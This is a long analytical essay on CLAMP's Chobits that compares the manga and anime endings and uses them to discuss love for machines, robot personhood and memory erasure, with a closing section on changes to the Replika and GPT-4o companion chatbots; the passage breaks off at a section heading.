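# Chobits as a parable of love, memory resets and personhood in companion machines

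## What happens in Chobits?

*Chobits* is a Japanese manga about Hideki Motosuwa, a poor student who finds a computer in the shape of a young woman lying in the rubbish, takes her home and comes to love her. CLAMP, a group of four women, wrote and drew it. Kodansha serialised it in *Weekly Young Magazine*, a comic magazine for young men, from September 2000 to October 2002, and collected its 88 chapters in eight volumes. Madhouse adapted it into a 26-episode anime television series, directed by Morio Asaka, which TBS broadcast between April and September 2002. The manga and anime share their characters and most of their plot, but their endings differ in ways that affect what kind of thing the computer is.

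The four members of CLAMP are Nanase Ohkawa, Satsuki Igarashi, Nekoi and Mokona. They began with self-published comics and made their commercial debut in 1989, according to the National Art Center, Tokyo's *Profile* of the group. In their early years they worked mainly for girls' magazines. *Cardcaptor Sakura*, which they began in 1996, made them famous abroad. In 1999 they moved into a boys' magazine with *Angelic Layer*, a story about a game played with electronic dolls. *Chobits* followed a year later as their first manga for older male readers. It takes place in the same world as *Angelic Layer*, some years on, when the company behind the dolls has begun making full-sized humanoid computers.

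CLAMP traced the idea for *Chobits* to a faulty computer. Igarashi recalled that the group's machine would report errors without explaining them, and the four members imagined how much easier life would be if it could explain the problem aloud in a cute voice. Ohkawa also wanted Chii to be a personal computer because this would increase the "emotional discomfort" of becoming attached to something that people regard as a lifeless machine. Garrity, in *Jason Thompson's House of 1000 Manga*, quotes an interview in which Ohkawa asked whether it is bad to fall in love with something that is not human or has no soul.

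Hideki was harder to get right. Ohkawa considered an aloof man who slowly warms up, then one obsessed with sex, but decided that neither would suit Chii and made him penniless and kind. *Chobits*, a note on the series from the National Art Center, Tokyo, describes the story of a beautiful girl who suddenly turns up at an unpopular young man's home as a classic of young men's comics. CLAMP used the convention knowingly and planned the stock supporting cast, including a childhood friend who never made it into the story.

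### Persocoms and the rumour about Chobits

*Pasokon* is the everyday Japanese word for a PC, but in the English versions of *Chobits*, "persocom" means only the human-shaped kind. A persocom handles mail, browses the web, keeps accounts and stores data, as any computer did in 2000. Her body passes for human except at the ears, where most models have large casings with connecting cables inside. Laptops in this world are persocoms small enough to ride on a person's shoulder. Most persocoms can do only what their installed software allows. Software that lets a persocom learn for herself is rare and found in custom-built machines.

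Persocoms are also property. People buy them at prices Hideki cannot afford, register them, sign them over to new owners and erase their memories at will. Garrity explains that a persocom can hold a job, but she earns the money for her owner. Male persocoms exist, but they appear mostly in the background of crowd scenes.

In the manga's final chapter, the inventor's widow explains why nobody calls these machines robots, according to CLAMP Wiki's *Chobits*, a page written by fans of the group. Her husband had left out the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov devised for his fictional robots. Those laws forbid a robot to harm a human and require it to obey. Chii is not bound by these laws, and at one point she knocks a man unconscious.

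Enthusiasts share a rumour that a special series of persocoms, the Chobits, have free will and real emotions. Minoru, the best-informed expert Hideki meets, thinks it is only a rumour. In the story, the inventor used "chobi" for anything small and adorable. CLAMP took the word from a cat at a place where Nekoi had once worked.

### Hideki and Chii

Hideki is 19 in the manga and 18 in the anime. The publisher's synopsis, Penguin Random House's *Chobits 20th Anniversary Edition 1*, calls him a college student, but he has not got that far: he failed to win a university place, left the family farm for a cram school in Tokyo, and works in a pub because his parents have stopped his allowance. One night he comes across a persocom with floor-length hair lying on a heap of rubbish bags, and he carries her home. Turning her on takes him some time, because her power switch sits where sex would trigger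 it, and triggering it resets her. On other persocoms the switch is in the ear. She wakes with no memory, looks at him with adoration and can say only "chi", so that becomes her name. (The spelling varies, as contributors to the fan-edited site TV Tropes point out: "Chi" is official for the manga and "Chii" for the anime.)

Chi is a disappointing computer. Stockmeier (2012), in *Chobits*, observes that she seems unable even to get online and that Hideki never uses her as the tool he wanted. A small persocom crashes when his neighbour connects it to her to find out what is wrong. Minoru's far more powerful machines cannot read her either. He concludes that she has almost no operating system, only a learning program, and that somebody must have custom-built her.

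Hideki teaches Chii words first, then errands and manners, fitting the lessons in between his classes and shifts at the pub. She copies his gestures and repeats whatever she hears, often at awkward moments. In time she finds steady work in a bakery. In the manga, she brings her first wages to Hideki. He is broke, and by the custom of that world the money is his, but he refuses it and sends her out to buy something for herself.

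Chii spends some of her money on picture books. Hideki had bought her the first volume of *A City with No People*, and she keeps looking for the next. The books describe a city whose streets are empty because everyone is indoors with a persocom, which is easier company than another human. Their narrator is searching for "the person just for me", the one human who will love her for herself. As Chii reads, she begins to hear a voice, and then meets Freya, a second girl inside her mind who looks exactly like her and knows about her past.

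Freya can also take over the body she shares with Chii. A man tricks Chii into a disreputable job, and she flees from it in a trance. Later a hacker kidnaps her and tries to break into her data, and Freya ties him up with his own cables. Both times, persocoms all over the city stop responding at the same moment, because Chii can reach every other persocom. After the second time, they report having heard a familiar voice.

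Persocoms have shaped the lives of nearly everyone around the pair. Hiromu Shinbo, Hideki's friend and classmate, owns Sumomo, the excitable miniature persocom that crashed. Their teacher, Takako Shimizu, has a husband so absorbed in his persocom that he once locked her out of the house and forgot about her, and she eventually runs away with Shinbo. Minoru Kokubunji, a rich twelve-year-old, built his persocom, Yuzuki, in the likeness of his dead sister. Hiroyasu Ueda, who owns the bakery, was once married to a persocom whose memory failed. Yumi Omura, who works with Hideki at the pub, has felt inferior to persocoms since she learned of that marriage. The hacker, Yoshiyuki Kojima, has to give his small, strictly truthful persocom, Kotoko, to Hideki after the kidnapping. Two more persocoms, Zima and Dita, watch Chii from a distance, with orders to stop her if she does what they fear she can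 do. Chitose Hibiya, the gentle landlady who gives Chii her clothes, turns out to have written the picture books.

### The program inside Chii

Hibiya is the widow of Ichiro Mihara, who invented persocoms. She could not have children, so he built her a daughter, Freya. When Freya grew melancholy for no reason Hibiya could see, he built a younger sister, Elda, to cheer her up. Freya had fallen in love with Mihara. She suppressed the feeling to protect her parents' happiness, and the strain slowly broke her. As Freya was failing, Elda took her sister's mind and memories into her own body to save them. Elda later lost her own memory, though the manga and anime differ on how, and Hideki found her and named her Chii. Hibiya wrote *A City with No People* to guide Chii, hoping she would find the love Freya could not have.

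Mihara also left in her a program that acts on all persocoms at once. The city-wide failures were partial runs of it. The two versions of the story differ from this point on.

| | Manga | Anime |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the program's full effect | Chii fails to find "the person just for me" | Chii finds him |
| What it does to other persocoms | Deletes the software with which they recognise individual people | Gives them the ability to feel |
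| Whom Zima and Dita work for | The Japanese government | A private organisation, the Syndicate |
| Whether Chobits have real emotions | Freya denies it | They do |
| Other persocoms at the end | Unchanged | Able to feel |

In the manga, the program is a penalty that takes effect if nobody loves Chii for herself. Persocoms everywhere would lose the ability to tell one human from another, so none could remain devoted to one person as a companion. If somebody does love her, the other persocoms stay as they were. In the anime the program is a gift, because Mihara thought of all persocoms as his children and wanted every one of them to share in Chii's happiness if she found it.

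### The two endings

In the manga's last volume, Chii has decided that Hideki is the one, and the program begins to activate. The power fails across the city and a water main bursts. Hideki finds Chii floating in the air. She tells him she loves him, and he says he loves her too. Dita tries to intervene, but Zima holds her back because he wants to see what Hideki will decide.

Then Freya takes control and makes sure Hideki knows that if he ever sleeps with Chii, she will reset and lose everything that makes her the Chii he knows. He answers that he will stay with Chii regardless. Freya adds that Chobits have no more feelings than other persocoms, and he stands by his answer. Freya asks him to take care of her sister and disappears, and Chii wakes in his arms.

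Summaries disagree about how much Hideki knows at this point. In the blurb of Kodansha's *Chobits 20th Anniversary Edition, Volume 4*, he learns of a power that threatens all persocoms and makes a decision that will determine their fate. The decision does determine their fate, but in chapter-by-chapter accounts he turns down Freya's offer to tell him what the power is, and Zima and Dita discuss it afterwards, in the final chapter. These accounts are the better guide because they follow the scene itself, while a blurb is written to sell the book. If they are right, Hideki chooses Chii without knowing that anything beyond the two of them is at stake.

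The anime reaches the same declaration of love in much the same way. Chii rises to the roof of the apartment house with her program running, and Zima again chooses not to intervene. According to SFE's *Chobits*, an entry in the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he reasons that whether the program does good or harm may depend on who is looking. This time the doubt comes from Chii. She has realised that she cannot do some things a human woman can, and she concludes that life with Hideki would be unbearable for her even if he loved her. She withdraws into herself and leaves the program unfinished. Freya, now alone in the body, says that both sisters have failed at love and asks Hibiya to end them. Hibiya gives the command over Hideki's protests.

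He keeps talking to what looks like an empty shell. Chii comes back, having decided that living without him would hurt more than living with him, and completes the program, which gives every persocom the ability to feel. The animators showed the change in the persocoms' eyes, which had been flat throughout the series and now, according to TV Tropes, look human. How Chii survives is unclear. Stockmeier describes her memory being erased and love somehow restoring it, with hardly any technical explanation, and the episode summaries offer none.

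The rule about the reset also matters less in the anime. The website Japan Powered describes it as a feature of the manga "but not so much" of the anime, and fans on TV Tropes read the anime as making an exception for "the person just for me". The manga has no such exception, and Hideki accepts the condition permanently.

Where the manga and anime endings conflict, the manga is the safer evidence of what CLAMP meant. The anime's ending is unlikely to be CLAMP's revision of the manga's, because TBS broadcast the last episode on 24 September 2002 and the manga did not finish in the magazine until October. It is also unclear how much of the anime's ending is CLAMP's. TV Tropes credits Ohkawa with the script of the final episode, but the episode list credits Tsuyoshi Tamai and has Ohkawa writing only the first. The episode list fits better with a March 2003 interview with Ohkawa, summarised in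 Animetics' *Via Newtype USA*, according to which she was less involved in making this series than in the *Cardcaptor Sakura* anime.

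## Can a human love a computer that may not be a person?

Ohkawa asked whether it is bad to fall in love with something that has no soul, and several people around Hideki face that question before he does. Shimizu and the human Yumi have suffered because men loved persocoms, and their stories dismay him. Garrity thinks Hideki grows more accepting of such love as he gets to know Minoru and Ueda, who love persocoms.

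### The harm persocoms do

Shimizu's husband is so absorbed in his persocom that he forgets her and accidentally locks her out. The experience leaves her unable to trust men. In the anime, according to TV Tropes, she asks Hideki whether a persocom is more fun to be with than a human, one episode before the truth about her marriage comes out.

Shimizu's marriage is odd evidence against the idea that a human can love a computer, because it was the strength of her husband's attachment to a persocom that wrecked it. She complains that he gave the persocom the attention he owed her, and she would have that complaint whether or not the persocom felt anything.

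Seventeen-year-old Yumi told Ueda that she loved him while she was working at his bakery, and found that he felt the same. Then she learned that his persocom wife had also been called Yumi. She assumed that he would compare her with the machine and find her inferior, so she left. Any mention of a human-sized persocom now upsets her, though she carries a tiny rabbit-shaped one on her key chain. Hideki eventually persuades her that Ueda would never have started a relationship with her unless he loved her for herself, and the couple get back together.

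So Yumi was wrong about Ueda. Her fear still had some basis, because persocoms do not age and their makers can design them to please. But a persocom can have this worry too. In the manga, Minoru built Yuzuki to resemble his dead sister, and she worries that she is not perfect enough for him.

In *A City with No People*, the harm has spread to everyone. The book warns that people opt out of human relationships because persocoms imitate the behaviour they want, according to CLAMP Wiki. The attraction, in a line quoted on TV Tropes, is that "It" can be a person's dream because "It" is not a person. The books also raise the possibility that love between a human and a persocom is one-sided, according to a summary on the fan-encyclopedia site Fandom.

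The philosopher John Sullins (2012), in *Robots, Love, and Sex*, describes how real people might end up in such a city. Someone who is good with computers can adjust a machine until it does what he wants. Other people have desires of their own, so living with them takes compromise and often hurts. Sullins thinks it would be a tragedy if the ease of a machine's company made us less tolerant of people who are not "preprogrammed to serve our every need".

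Shimizu's husband fits this description well, but Hideki does not, because Chii is useless as a computer and needs a lot of care. Hibiya's books are better read as a warning about choosing a persocom because she is easy to be with. Hibiya cannot have meant them simply to condemn loving persocoms, because she wrote them to help one find a human who would love her.

### Hibiya's grief, and two persocoms in love

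In the seventh volume of the manga, Hibiya tells Hideki how she grieved when an early humanoid computer broke. Her husband told her that this was only natural, even though the machine was not alive. "You care because you are alive — because you have a heart," he said.

Mihara's explanation would apply even to grief for a computer that felt nothing. Sullins mentions similar attachments outside fiction, such as car enthusiasts who fall in love with a car and people who spent hours tending a Tamagotchi, an electronic pet. Their feelings can be real without the machine returning them.

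Zima and Dita are harder to explain this way, because neither is human. In the manga, Zima is Japan's national data bank in human form, and Dita is the persocom who guards him from intruders. Zima loves her, but Dita insists that persocoms cannot have feelings and denies having any for him. He observes that she has a temper, even if her program does not recognise it as one. According to TV Tropes, he regards the two of them as "practically human" and is sure that the Chobits are closer still to being human. Zima and Dita last appear in each other's arms, after Dita protests once more.

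Zima and Dita are both persocoms, so any love between them cannot be a human's love reflected back at him. That makes them the best evidence in the manga that persocoms can love, though it is far from conclusive. Zima says that persocoms feel, Dita says that they do not, and a reader has no way to check whether either of them feels anything.

### Three questions

The characters talk as if there were one thing to decide, but there are three:

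- Is the human's love real?
- Does the machine love back?
- Is the machine a person, who counts morally in her own right and is not property?

Loving someone, being loved in return, and having moral or legal standing do not always go together. Freya loved Mihara, who loved his wife, and nobody thinks her love less real because he did not return it. A dog may adore its owner and still be property. In the anime, as SF Encyclopedia notes, one of Chii's kidnappers remarks that hers is a name you would give a pet. Something might also deserve moral consideration without being able to love anyone.

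Minoru tells Hideki that he has fun with Yuzuki but sometimes feels sad afterwards. "The more fun I have, the sadder I get," he says. He does not seem to doubt that he is fond of her, so his sadness is easier to understand as doubt about what, if anything, she feels.

### What Hideki's answer settles

All three questions come up in the manga's climax. After Hideki accepts the condition about the reset, Freya rejects the belief that would make his choice comfortable, telling him that Chobits have no feelings, only programs. She calls the legend "wishful thinking," a lie that came from people's desire and guilt.

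The mention of guilt is important. A speech in the same volume gives the reasoning behind the wish. If something that is not human had emotions, it would count as alive, and then loving it "wouldn't be wrong". So people who loved persocoms had a motive to believe in persocoms with feelings. Their reasoning, and Freya's attack on it, can be set out like this:

1. It is wrong to love something that has no feelings.
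2. Persocoms have no feelings.
3. So it is wrong to love a persocom.

Believers in the legend escape the conclusion by denying the second step, at least for Chobits. Freya says that they cannot have that escape.

Hideki replies, "Chi's heart is real. It beats inside of me." He rejects the first step by treating his love as something that does not need Chii's feelings to justify it, and he offers no evidence that she feels anything. Freya accepts his answer, which is much the same as what Mihara had told Hibiya.

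This works as a defence of Hideki's own love. He still loves Chii after Freya has told him the worst, so his love cannot be due only to a mistake about her.

The heart that beats inside Hideki is his own, however much Chii has to do with it, so it does not show that she loves him. If Freya is right, he will spend his life with someone who feels nothing for him, and his devotion will not change that. Writers on robots disagree about what to call such an arrangement. Loh and Loh (2023) summarise two of the positions in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*. Eva Weber-Guskar, writing about the companion chatbot Replika, denies that people can have the kind of relationship with it that they have with each other, but she does not think the lack of mutual emotion rules out every affective relationship. Sherry Turkle is much less accommodating and holds that "simulated love is never love." Hideki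 could agree with Turkle that Chii does not love him and still defend his love for her.

Hideki's answer also does not show that Chii is a person. Loh and Loh also describe David Gunkel's view that a robot's moral status depends less on the robot than on whom we include when we say "we". On a view like that, perhaps Hideki makes Chii a person by treating her as one. But if she was a person when she was lying on the rubbish heap, with nobody to include her, then somebody had done something terrible to her, and Hideki's later love cannot be what made it terrible.

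Garrity reads the ending similarly. In her view, CLAMP repeatedly make it impossible to tell whether Chii thinks or feels as a human does, and conclude that it does not matter because the human's feelings have meaning anyway. She finds this "less than comforting". Hideki can love Chii whether or not she has an inner life, but if she does have one, that matters a good deal to her.

Stockmeier takes Freya at her word and concludes that, in the manga, machines with real emotions exist only in the minds of people who want them. This reading relies too heavily on one speech. Freya's own history is evidence against her claim, since unrequited love is supposed to have destroyed her. Perhaps "love" was only Hibiya's word for a program fault, or perhaps Freya is wrong about herself, as Dita may be. Freya also has a reason to put the case as harshly as she can, because she is testing whether Hideki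 would stay with her sister even on those terms. Garrity's view that it is "impossible to tell" fits the manga better.

### The anime gives persocoms feelings

The anime's plot settles whether the machine can love back, so nobody has to love it without knowing. Stockmeier concedes that this version undermines the debunking interpretation because it makes the legend true.

This ending is happier but less useful for thinking about the problem, because Hideki no longer has to keep loving Chii after learning that she feels nothing. The persocoms' redrawn eyes also provide a kind of evidence of feeling that nobody has for real machines.

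The anime also makes the question of personhood more urgent without answering it. A persocom who became able that morning to love, and presumably to be miserable, would still be registered to an owner who had bought her as an appliance. Shutting down Freya at her own request is also much more serious if she can suffer.

### Would Chii's behaviour be enough?

If Chii said "I love you," should Hideki believe her, given only the manga's evidence? The artificial-intelligence expert David Levy (2007), in *Love+Sex with Robots*, and Sullins disagree about what a robot's declaration of love is worth. Neither was making a point about *Chobits*, so applying their dispute to Chii goes beyond what they wrote.

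Levy would believe a robot that said "I love you", provided that the rest of its behaviour was consistent with the words. We accept a robot's statement that it feels hot if the room is hot, and its complaint that a piano is too loud if the piano sounds too loud to us. He sees no good reason to treat a declaration of love differently when it comes from a robot we know to be emotionally intelligent.

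Chii does well on Levy's test. She brings Hideki her first wages, tells him that she loves him and chooses rings for them both. Contributors to TV Tropes make a very similar argument, that persocoms in love behave just as humans in love do and that Hideki's friends could see what Chii felt long before he could. The test also weakens Freya's claim that "we have no feelings". If a machine's words count only when its conduct supports them, it would be strange to accept this claim from Freya, who broke down over a man she could not have.

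But the comparison with heat is weaker than it looks, because a thermometer can confirm only that the room is hot, and the dispute is over whether the robot feels hot. A thermostat also responds to temperature, and, as Sullins remarks, nobody concludes that it cares about the people whose house it keeps warm.

Sullins's main reply is that people are easily convinced they are loved. He cites work by Gilbert and Jones, who found that people took a declaration of love to be sincere even after they had begged for it with words such as "just tell me that you love me". If a human can convince us this easily, being convinced by a robot proves very little. Sullins does not infer that robots can never love. But he writes that "love is more than behavior", and he concludes that engineers will find it much easier to build a machine that people believe loves them than one that does.

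The experiment weakens Levy's case somewhat, but it does not quite test his proposal. Levy asks for a whole pattern of behaviour, so a few words extracted by pleading are poor evidence by his standard too. A better objection is that a consistent pattern means less in a machine. People who fake love have to act against their own wishes, and sooner or later they usually slip. A machine built to please can be consistent for ever without effort, because it has no contrary wishes to suppress.

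We should therefore look for behaviour that nobody designed. Chii gazes at Hideki with adoration from the moment he switches her on, before she knows anything about him. That seems designed, as does her search for "the person just for me". But nobody specified that this person should be Hideki. She comes to choose him after living with him, working and reading, and she fights off a man she does not want. This is some evidence that she loves him, though it falls well short of proof.

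Hideki is unlikely to make the mistake that worries Sullins. Early in the manga he reminds himself that Chii is a machine, "like a toaster or a microwave", and he is among the last to notice her devotion. Sullins does not want roboticists to build machines that manipulate their users with lies. Freya instead volunteers the fact most likely to drive Hideki away.

Sullins also argues, drawing on Plato's *Symposium*, that love should make the lover better through an encounter with someone who is more than a reflection of what he thought he wanted. He fears that love affairs with robots will be one-sided and fail this test. Hideki's love may well be one-sided, but it does change him. He carries Chii home hoping to use her for email and pornography, and ends up promising to take care of her without ever sleeping with her.

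### "Programmed to feel that way"

Yuzuki raises an objection that applies even if no one is fooled. She tells Chii that she knows she loves Minoru only because he programmed her to. This raises the question of whether what she feels is love at all.

Levy rightly replies that knowing somebody designed a robot to express love does not justify denying that the love exists. The origin of a feeling does not settle whether it is real. Humans did not choose their capacity for love either. Sullins himself reports a theory from evolutionary psychology that adult romance grew out of the bond between infants and the mothers who cared for them. If having a cause outside our control made love unreal, human love would be unreal too. A line in the manga's seventh volume makes the same comparison when it treats "computer code or DNA" as an unimportant difference.

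Yuzuki's conduct helps her case a little. She tries to break into Zima's data for Minoru's sake, at great risk to herself, and according to TV Tropes, he never ordered her to. Still, the reply shows only that a programmed love could be real. It doesn't settle whether Yuzuki feels anything when she says she loves him.

Comparing Yuzuki's program to human DNA also hides a difference in who benefits. Evolution gains nothing when people fall in love, but Minoru owns Yuzuki and wrote the program that makes her devoted to him. Sullins says of such cases that building a slave who wants to be a slave does not clear the master of slavery. So the more convincing Yuzuki's love becomes, the worse her position looks. The same is true of Chii. Hideki lets her keep her wages and means to stay with her for life, but he still owns her after he answers Freya.

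## What is lost when a persocom's memory is erased?

In its blurb for the fifth volume of the manga, reproduced in the Round Rock public library's catalogue entry *Chobits. 5*, Tokyopop asks, "If a persocom's memories are stored on a hard drive, are they real?" The fact that anyone can wipe the drive is a poor reason to doubt the memories. A stroke can destroy a human's memories too, and nobody concludes that they were never real.

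It is harder to say what disappears along with the memories. Five persocoms in the story lose theirs or come close to it.

| Persocom | What she loses or might lose | Who decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elda | Her whole life with her family | Manga: nobody, as a side effect of saving Freya. Anime: Hibiya | Her body, Freya's mind inside it, and Hibiya's love |
| Ueda's wife | Her marriage, a little at a time | Ueda, who refuses a repair | Fragments, until she dies |
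| Yuzuki | Much of her data about Minoru's dead sister | Minoru, who declines to restore it | Yuzuki herself, whom he loves |
| Kotoko | Her memory of the kidnapping | Her owner, so Hideki and Shinbo have her change owners | All her memories |
| Chii | Everything since Hideki found her | Hideki, or anyone else who reaches the switch | Her body, but not the Chii he knows |

### Ueda's wife and the memory view

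The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1694 that memory makes someone the same person over time. On his view, a woman today is the same person as a girl in the past if she can remember the girl's thoughts and actions as her own. Having the same body is neither enough nor necessary. Locke imagined a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, moving into the body of a cobbler. He thought the resulting person would be the prince, even though the neighbours would see the cobbler.

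Thomas Reid objected to Locke's view in 1785 on the grounds that people forget things. An old general may remember capturing a flag as a young officer but not being flogged as a boy, although the young officer still remembered the flogging. Locke would have to say that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Later defenders of the memory view therefore required only a chain of overlapping memories from one stage of life to the next. Erasing all memories at once breaks that chain, although ordinary forgetting does not.

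Ueda seems to hold a similar view. He bought his persocom to do the bakery's accounts, fell in love with her and married her. Then her hard disk developed a fault and her memory began to fail. A technician might have moved her data to a new drive, but the transfer could have lost her memories, and Ueda refused it because he felt she would not be the same person without them. TV Tropes adds that her model had gone out of production and that one expert after another casually told him to buy a new persocom, which he also refused to do.

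The memory view explains why the husband refused both a replacement and a repair. A new persocom would remember nothing of the marriage, even if she looked exactly like his wife, and a repaired one might not remember it either. The experts thought of her as a replaceable product, but he had lived with one particular persocom.

Still, the untreated fault was destroying the same memories. If they were what mattered, a risky transfer early on, while most of them were intact, looks better than certain decline. Ueda's choice is easier to defend later in his persocom's illness, when she could retain nothing for more than a few seconds but sometimes suddenly recalled a scrap of their life together. So some of the memories were still on the disk, and a failed transfer could have destroyed them.

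One night Ueda, lost in thought, walked into the path of a truck. His wife pushed him clear, and it hit her instead. Summaries of the scene call it a moment of clarity, which suggests that she remembered him. If so, the rescue fits the memory view well. But her last word to him was "Konnichiwa", an ordinary hello and the default greeting of a newly activated persocom with no memories. She may have saved him without recognising him, which would mean that she still cared for him after losing her memory of him.

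Ueda treated her as though she were still there. He watched over her constantly to stop her from wandering off, and after the accident he held a funeral, which became a media sensation because people found it so odd to mourn a broken persocom. TV Tropes fairly compares her condition to dementia. Few people who care for a spouse with dementia believe that the person they married no longer exists, although a strict version of the memory view comes close to implying this. Ueda's reason for refusing the repair fits the memory view better than his later devotion does.

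### Did Elda survive?

Elda's case is harder, partly because accounts of it conflict. According to a Goodreads review, in the manga's seventh volume storing Freya's memories makes Elda crash and lose her own. Before she loses consciousness, she asks her parents to leave her somewhere outside the family, because she is afraid that with Freya's memories she will wake up and choose Mihara too.

In some retellings Elda also asks her parents to erase her. The more detailed summaries of the volume mention only her request to be left outside, so the erasure in the manga was probably an accidental result of a rescue. In the anime, Hibiya deliberately reset Elda after Mihara's death. Nobody in that version knew that Elda had taken in her sister Freya's heart, so Hibiya could not have known that the reset also put Freya at risk.

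A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Characters in Chobits* also claims that Elda's memories were on a disc that Hideki accidentally left behind in the rubbish. The page cites no source for this, and the volume summaries don't mention a disc, so the claim is best ignored.

The manga's version closely resembles Locke's prince and cobbler. Freya's body broke, but her memories survived in the body of Elda, whose own memories were erased. If memory makes the person, Freya lived, Elda died, and the young woman Hideki carried home was someone new.

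Hibiya still treats Chii as her daughter, looking after her and guiding her without revealing that she is her mother. The memory view can explain this, though it looks like evidence against it. Locke distinguished being the same human being, which depends on the living body, from being the same person, which depends on consciousness. Whether someone is your daughter depends on where she came from, which an erasure cannot change. The parents of a child with total amnesia are still her parents. So Hibiya may be right that Chii is her daughter even if Elda no longer exists.

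Elda's request is harder for Locke to explain. She wanted to avoid Freya's fate, and people do not normally try to prevent their own heartbreak if they expect to be gone before it can happen. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1970. Suppose someone tells you he will torture you tomorrow, but will wipe all your memories first. Most people would still be terrified. If their fear is reasonable, losing every memory does not turn the victim into someone else.

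Elda seems to expect that she will be the one who wakes up, though she could be mistaken. She might also have been thinking of Freya, whose mind would be in the same body, or have cared about whoever came after her.

If Elda did survive, it is hard to say what made Chii the same person. Chii kept Elda's search for "the person just for me", but her sister Freya was searching too and, according to TV Tropes, had picked Mihara, so the search cannot be what distinguished Elda. That leaves the body and whatever Elda's learning program had that Freya's did not. Chii eventually learns about her past when Freya tells her a simplified version of it, while Hibiya is telling Hideki the full story. She does not remember it, but learns it as an adopted child might learn about her birth family.

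### Yuzuki's lost data and Kotoko's evidence

Minoru gave Yuzuki everything he could remember about his sister Kaede, including her likes, dislikes and behavior. When Yuzuki tries to break into Zima's data, Dita's counterattack destroys much of the data about Kaede. The Goodreads reviewer puts the damage at half of Yuzuki's personality data. Minoru could enter it again, but he declines because he has come to love Yuzuki for who she is and no longer wants her to live in Kaede's shadow.

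On the memory view, Yuzuki has lost surprisingly little. The data she lost came from Minoru's memories of Kaede, and Yuzuki had not lived through any of it. She could know what Kaede liked without remembering liking it. So the data could never have turned Yuzuki into Kaede, and Yuzuki can survive losing it as long as she remembers her own two years or so with Minoru.

But Kaede's habits had also shaped how Yuzuki behaved from the day Minoru first switched her on. If character matters to who someone is, the attack changed her a good deal, and Minoru is choosing to leave her that way. She would probably agree, since she had already told Chii that she could never replace his sister. Even so, Minoru makes the decision, and he would have had the same power if he had wanted Kaede back.

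Kotoko risks losing only one memory. She saw Kojima hold Chii captive, and he could delete that memory because he owns Kotoko, so Hideki and Shinbo force him to sign Kotoko over. Deleting the memory would have wronged Chii, because her kidnapper would have got rid of a witness who always tells the truth. It would not have made Kotoko a different person, since she would still have remembered nearly everything else.

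Making Hideki Kotoko's owner protects the evidence in her memory but gives her no right to keep it. He can now delete that memory just as Kojima could, and Kotoko is safe only because Hideki is a kinder owner.

A reliable backup would remove most of these difficulties, but CLAMP deliberately withhold one where it would matter most. Ueda's wife might not survive a transfer, and nobody can read Chii's data, let alone copy it. Copying would also create a problem for the memory view. If a technician had made two working copies of Ueda's wife, both would have remembered the wedding, but they could not both have been the one persocom he married.

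### What the switch asks of Hideki

In the manga, Hideki cannot sleep with Chii without erasing her memory and losing the Chii he knows. In *You're the One*, a review of the series, Nicoll (2019) concludes that if the two do love each other, their love will have to be chaste.

After a reset, Chii's face and voice would be the same. She would presumably wake as she did the first time, gaze at Hideki adoringly and start learning to speak. A man who wanted only a beautiful persocom to adore him would lose nothing he cared about, but Hideki would lose the Chii who brought him her first wages and chose their rings. His promise is therefore better evidence of whom he loves than his speech about Chii's heart being real, because the promise makes sense only if he loves this particular Chii rather than any persocom in her body.

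If the memory view is right, a reset would kill Chi. If Williams is right, she would survive but be terribly injured, because she would forget everyone she knows and everything she has learned. Hideki should refuse a reset in either case, so he does not have to decide which view is right before making his promise.

Hideki had already pressed the switch once, on the night he found Chi. Her memories of being Elda were gone by then, in both the manga and the anime, so he erased nobody. But he had no way of knowing that, and thought he was starting up a computer.

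The switch also leaves Chii's life in the hands of people who care much less about her than Hideki does. A man tricks her into working at a peep show, where she is assaulted. Harper (2022), in *Love, Agency, and Androids*, describes the assault as a danger to her life as well as a violation, because it could have triggered a reset. Kojima also touches her without her consent, and could have ended her existence as Chii in the same way. Freya saves her, and Harper compares Freya to a panic button that goes off whenever someone comes close to the switch.

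Freya is gone by the end of the manga. Chii may still be able to defend herself, since the power Freya used came from the body they shared. If she can't, her survival depends on Hideki's self-restraint and on other people leaving her alone. Hideki has made a generous promise, but Chii should not have to depend on it. Mihara could have put the switch in her ear, like every other persocom's, or required a password.

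In the manga, nobody can safely touch the switch, and as Garrity points out, that includes even the person Chii was made to look for. The anime suggests an exception for someone who loves her, which would give the design some logic. In its seventh episode, Freya warns Chii to let nobody touch her there until someone who truly loves her appears.

Chii also doesn't weigh the choice herself in the manga, because Freya and Hideki settle it before she wakes. Hideki's answer protects her, so she has little reason to object, but they are discussing her memory and her body. The anime does better here, because Chii decides for herself whether she can bear to live with Hideki.

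### When real companions change

Companies that run companion chatbots can alter or withdraw them without asking their users. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companions had turned cold or become someone else. The following month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the Replika update through users' reactions and experiments in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users tended to feel that the update had broken the continuity of their companion's identity, and this feeling was associated with mourning the old companion and valuing the new one less. Users also felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

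This is good evidence that people can grieve for a companion whose app is still running. But like Ueda's funeral, it is evidence about the mourner, and it does not show that the chatbot lost anything it cared about.

Replika's users were mostly not complaining about lost memories. A chatbot of this kind uses a language model to produce replies and can also store notes and past conversations for the model to draw on. A company can erase these records without changing the model, which is roughly what a reset would do to Chii. It can also keep the records and change the model, so the chatbot still has the user's name and history but answers in a different manner.

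OpenAI did the latter in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Users could still open their old conversations, but some who had treated GPT-4o as a friend said they had lost it. After the protests, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

These users would have had little to mourn if stored memories were all that mattered. But the memory view requires remembering from the inside, and it is doubtful that a new model does that when it reads an old model's notes. The new model has information about conversations it took no part in, which puts it closer to the position of Yuzuki, who has data about Kaede.

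Mihara's penalty program in the manga would have done something similar to every persocom at once. According to Wikipedia, it was meant to spare them the pain of unrequited love. Nothing suggests that it would have affected their memories, so a persocom might have remembered years with her owner and still not recognized him.

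## How have critics and writers on robot companions used Chobits?

Critics have written more about how *Chobits* treats women than about what it implies for machines. John Stephens and Mio Bryce discussed both in a 2004 article, one of the fullest scholarly readings of the manga. They compared it with other manga about a boy and an artificial girl, mainly Ken Akamatsu's *A.I. Love You* and Masakazu Katsura's *Video Girl Ai*, and argued that such stories retell a very old folktale.

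### The heavenly bride

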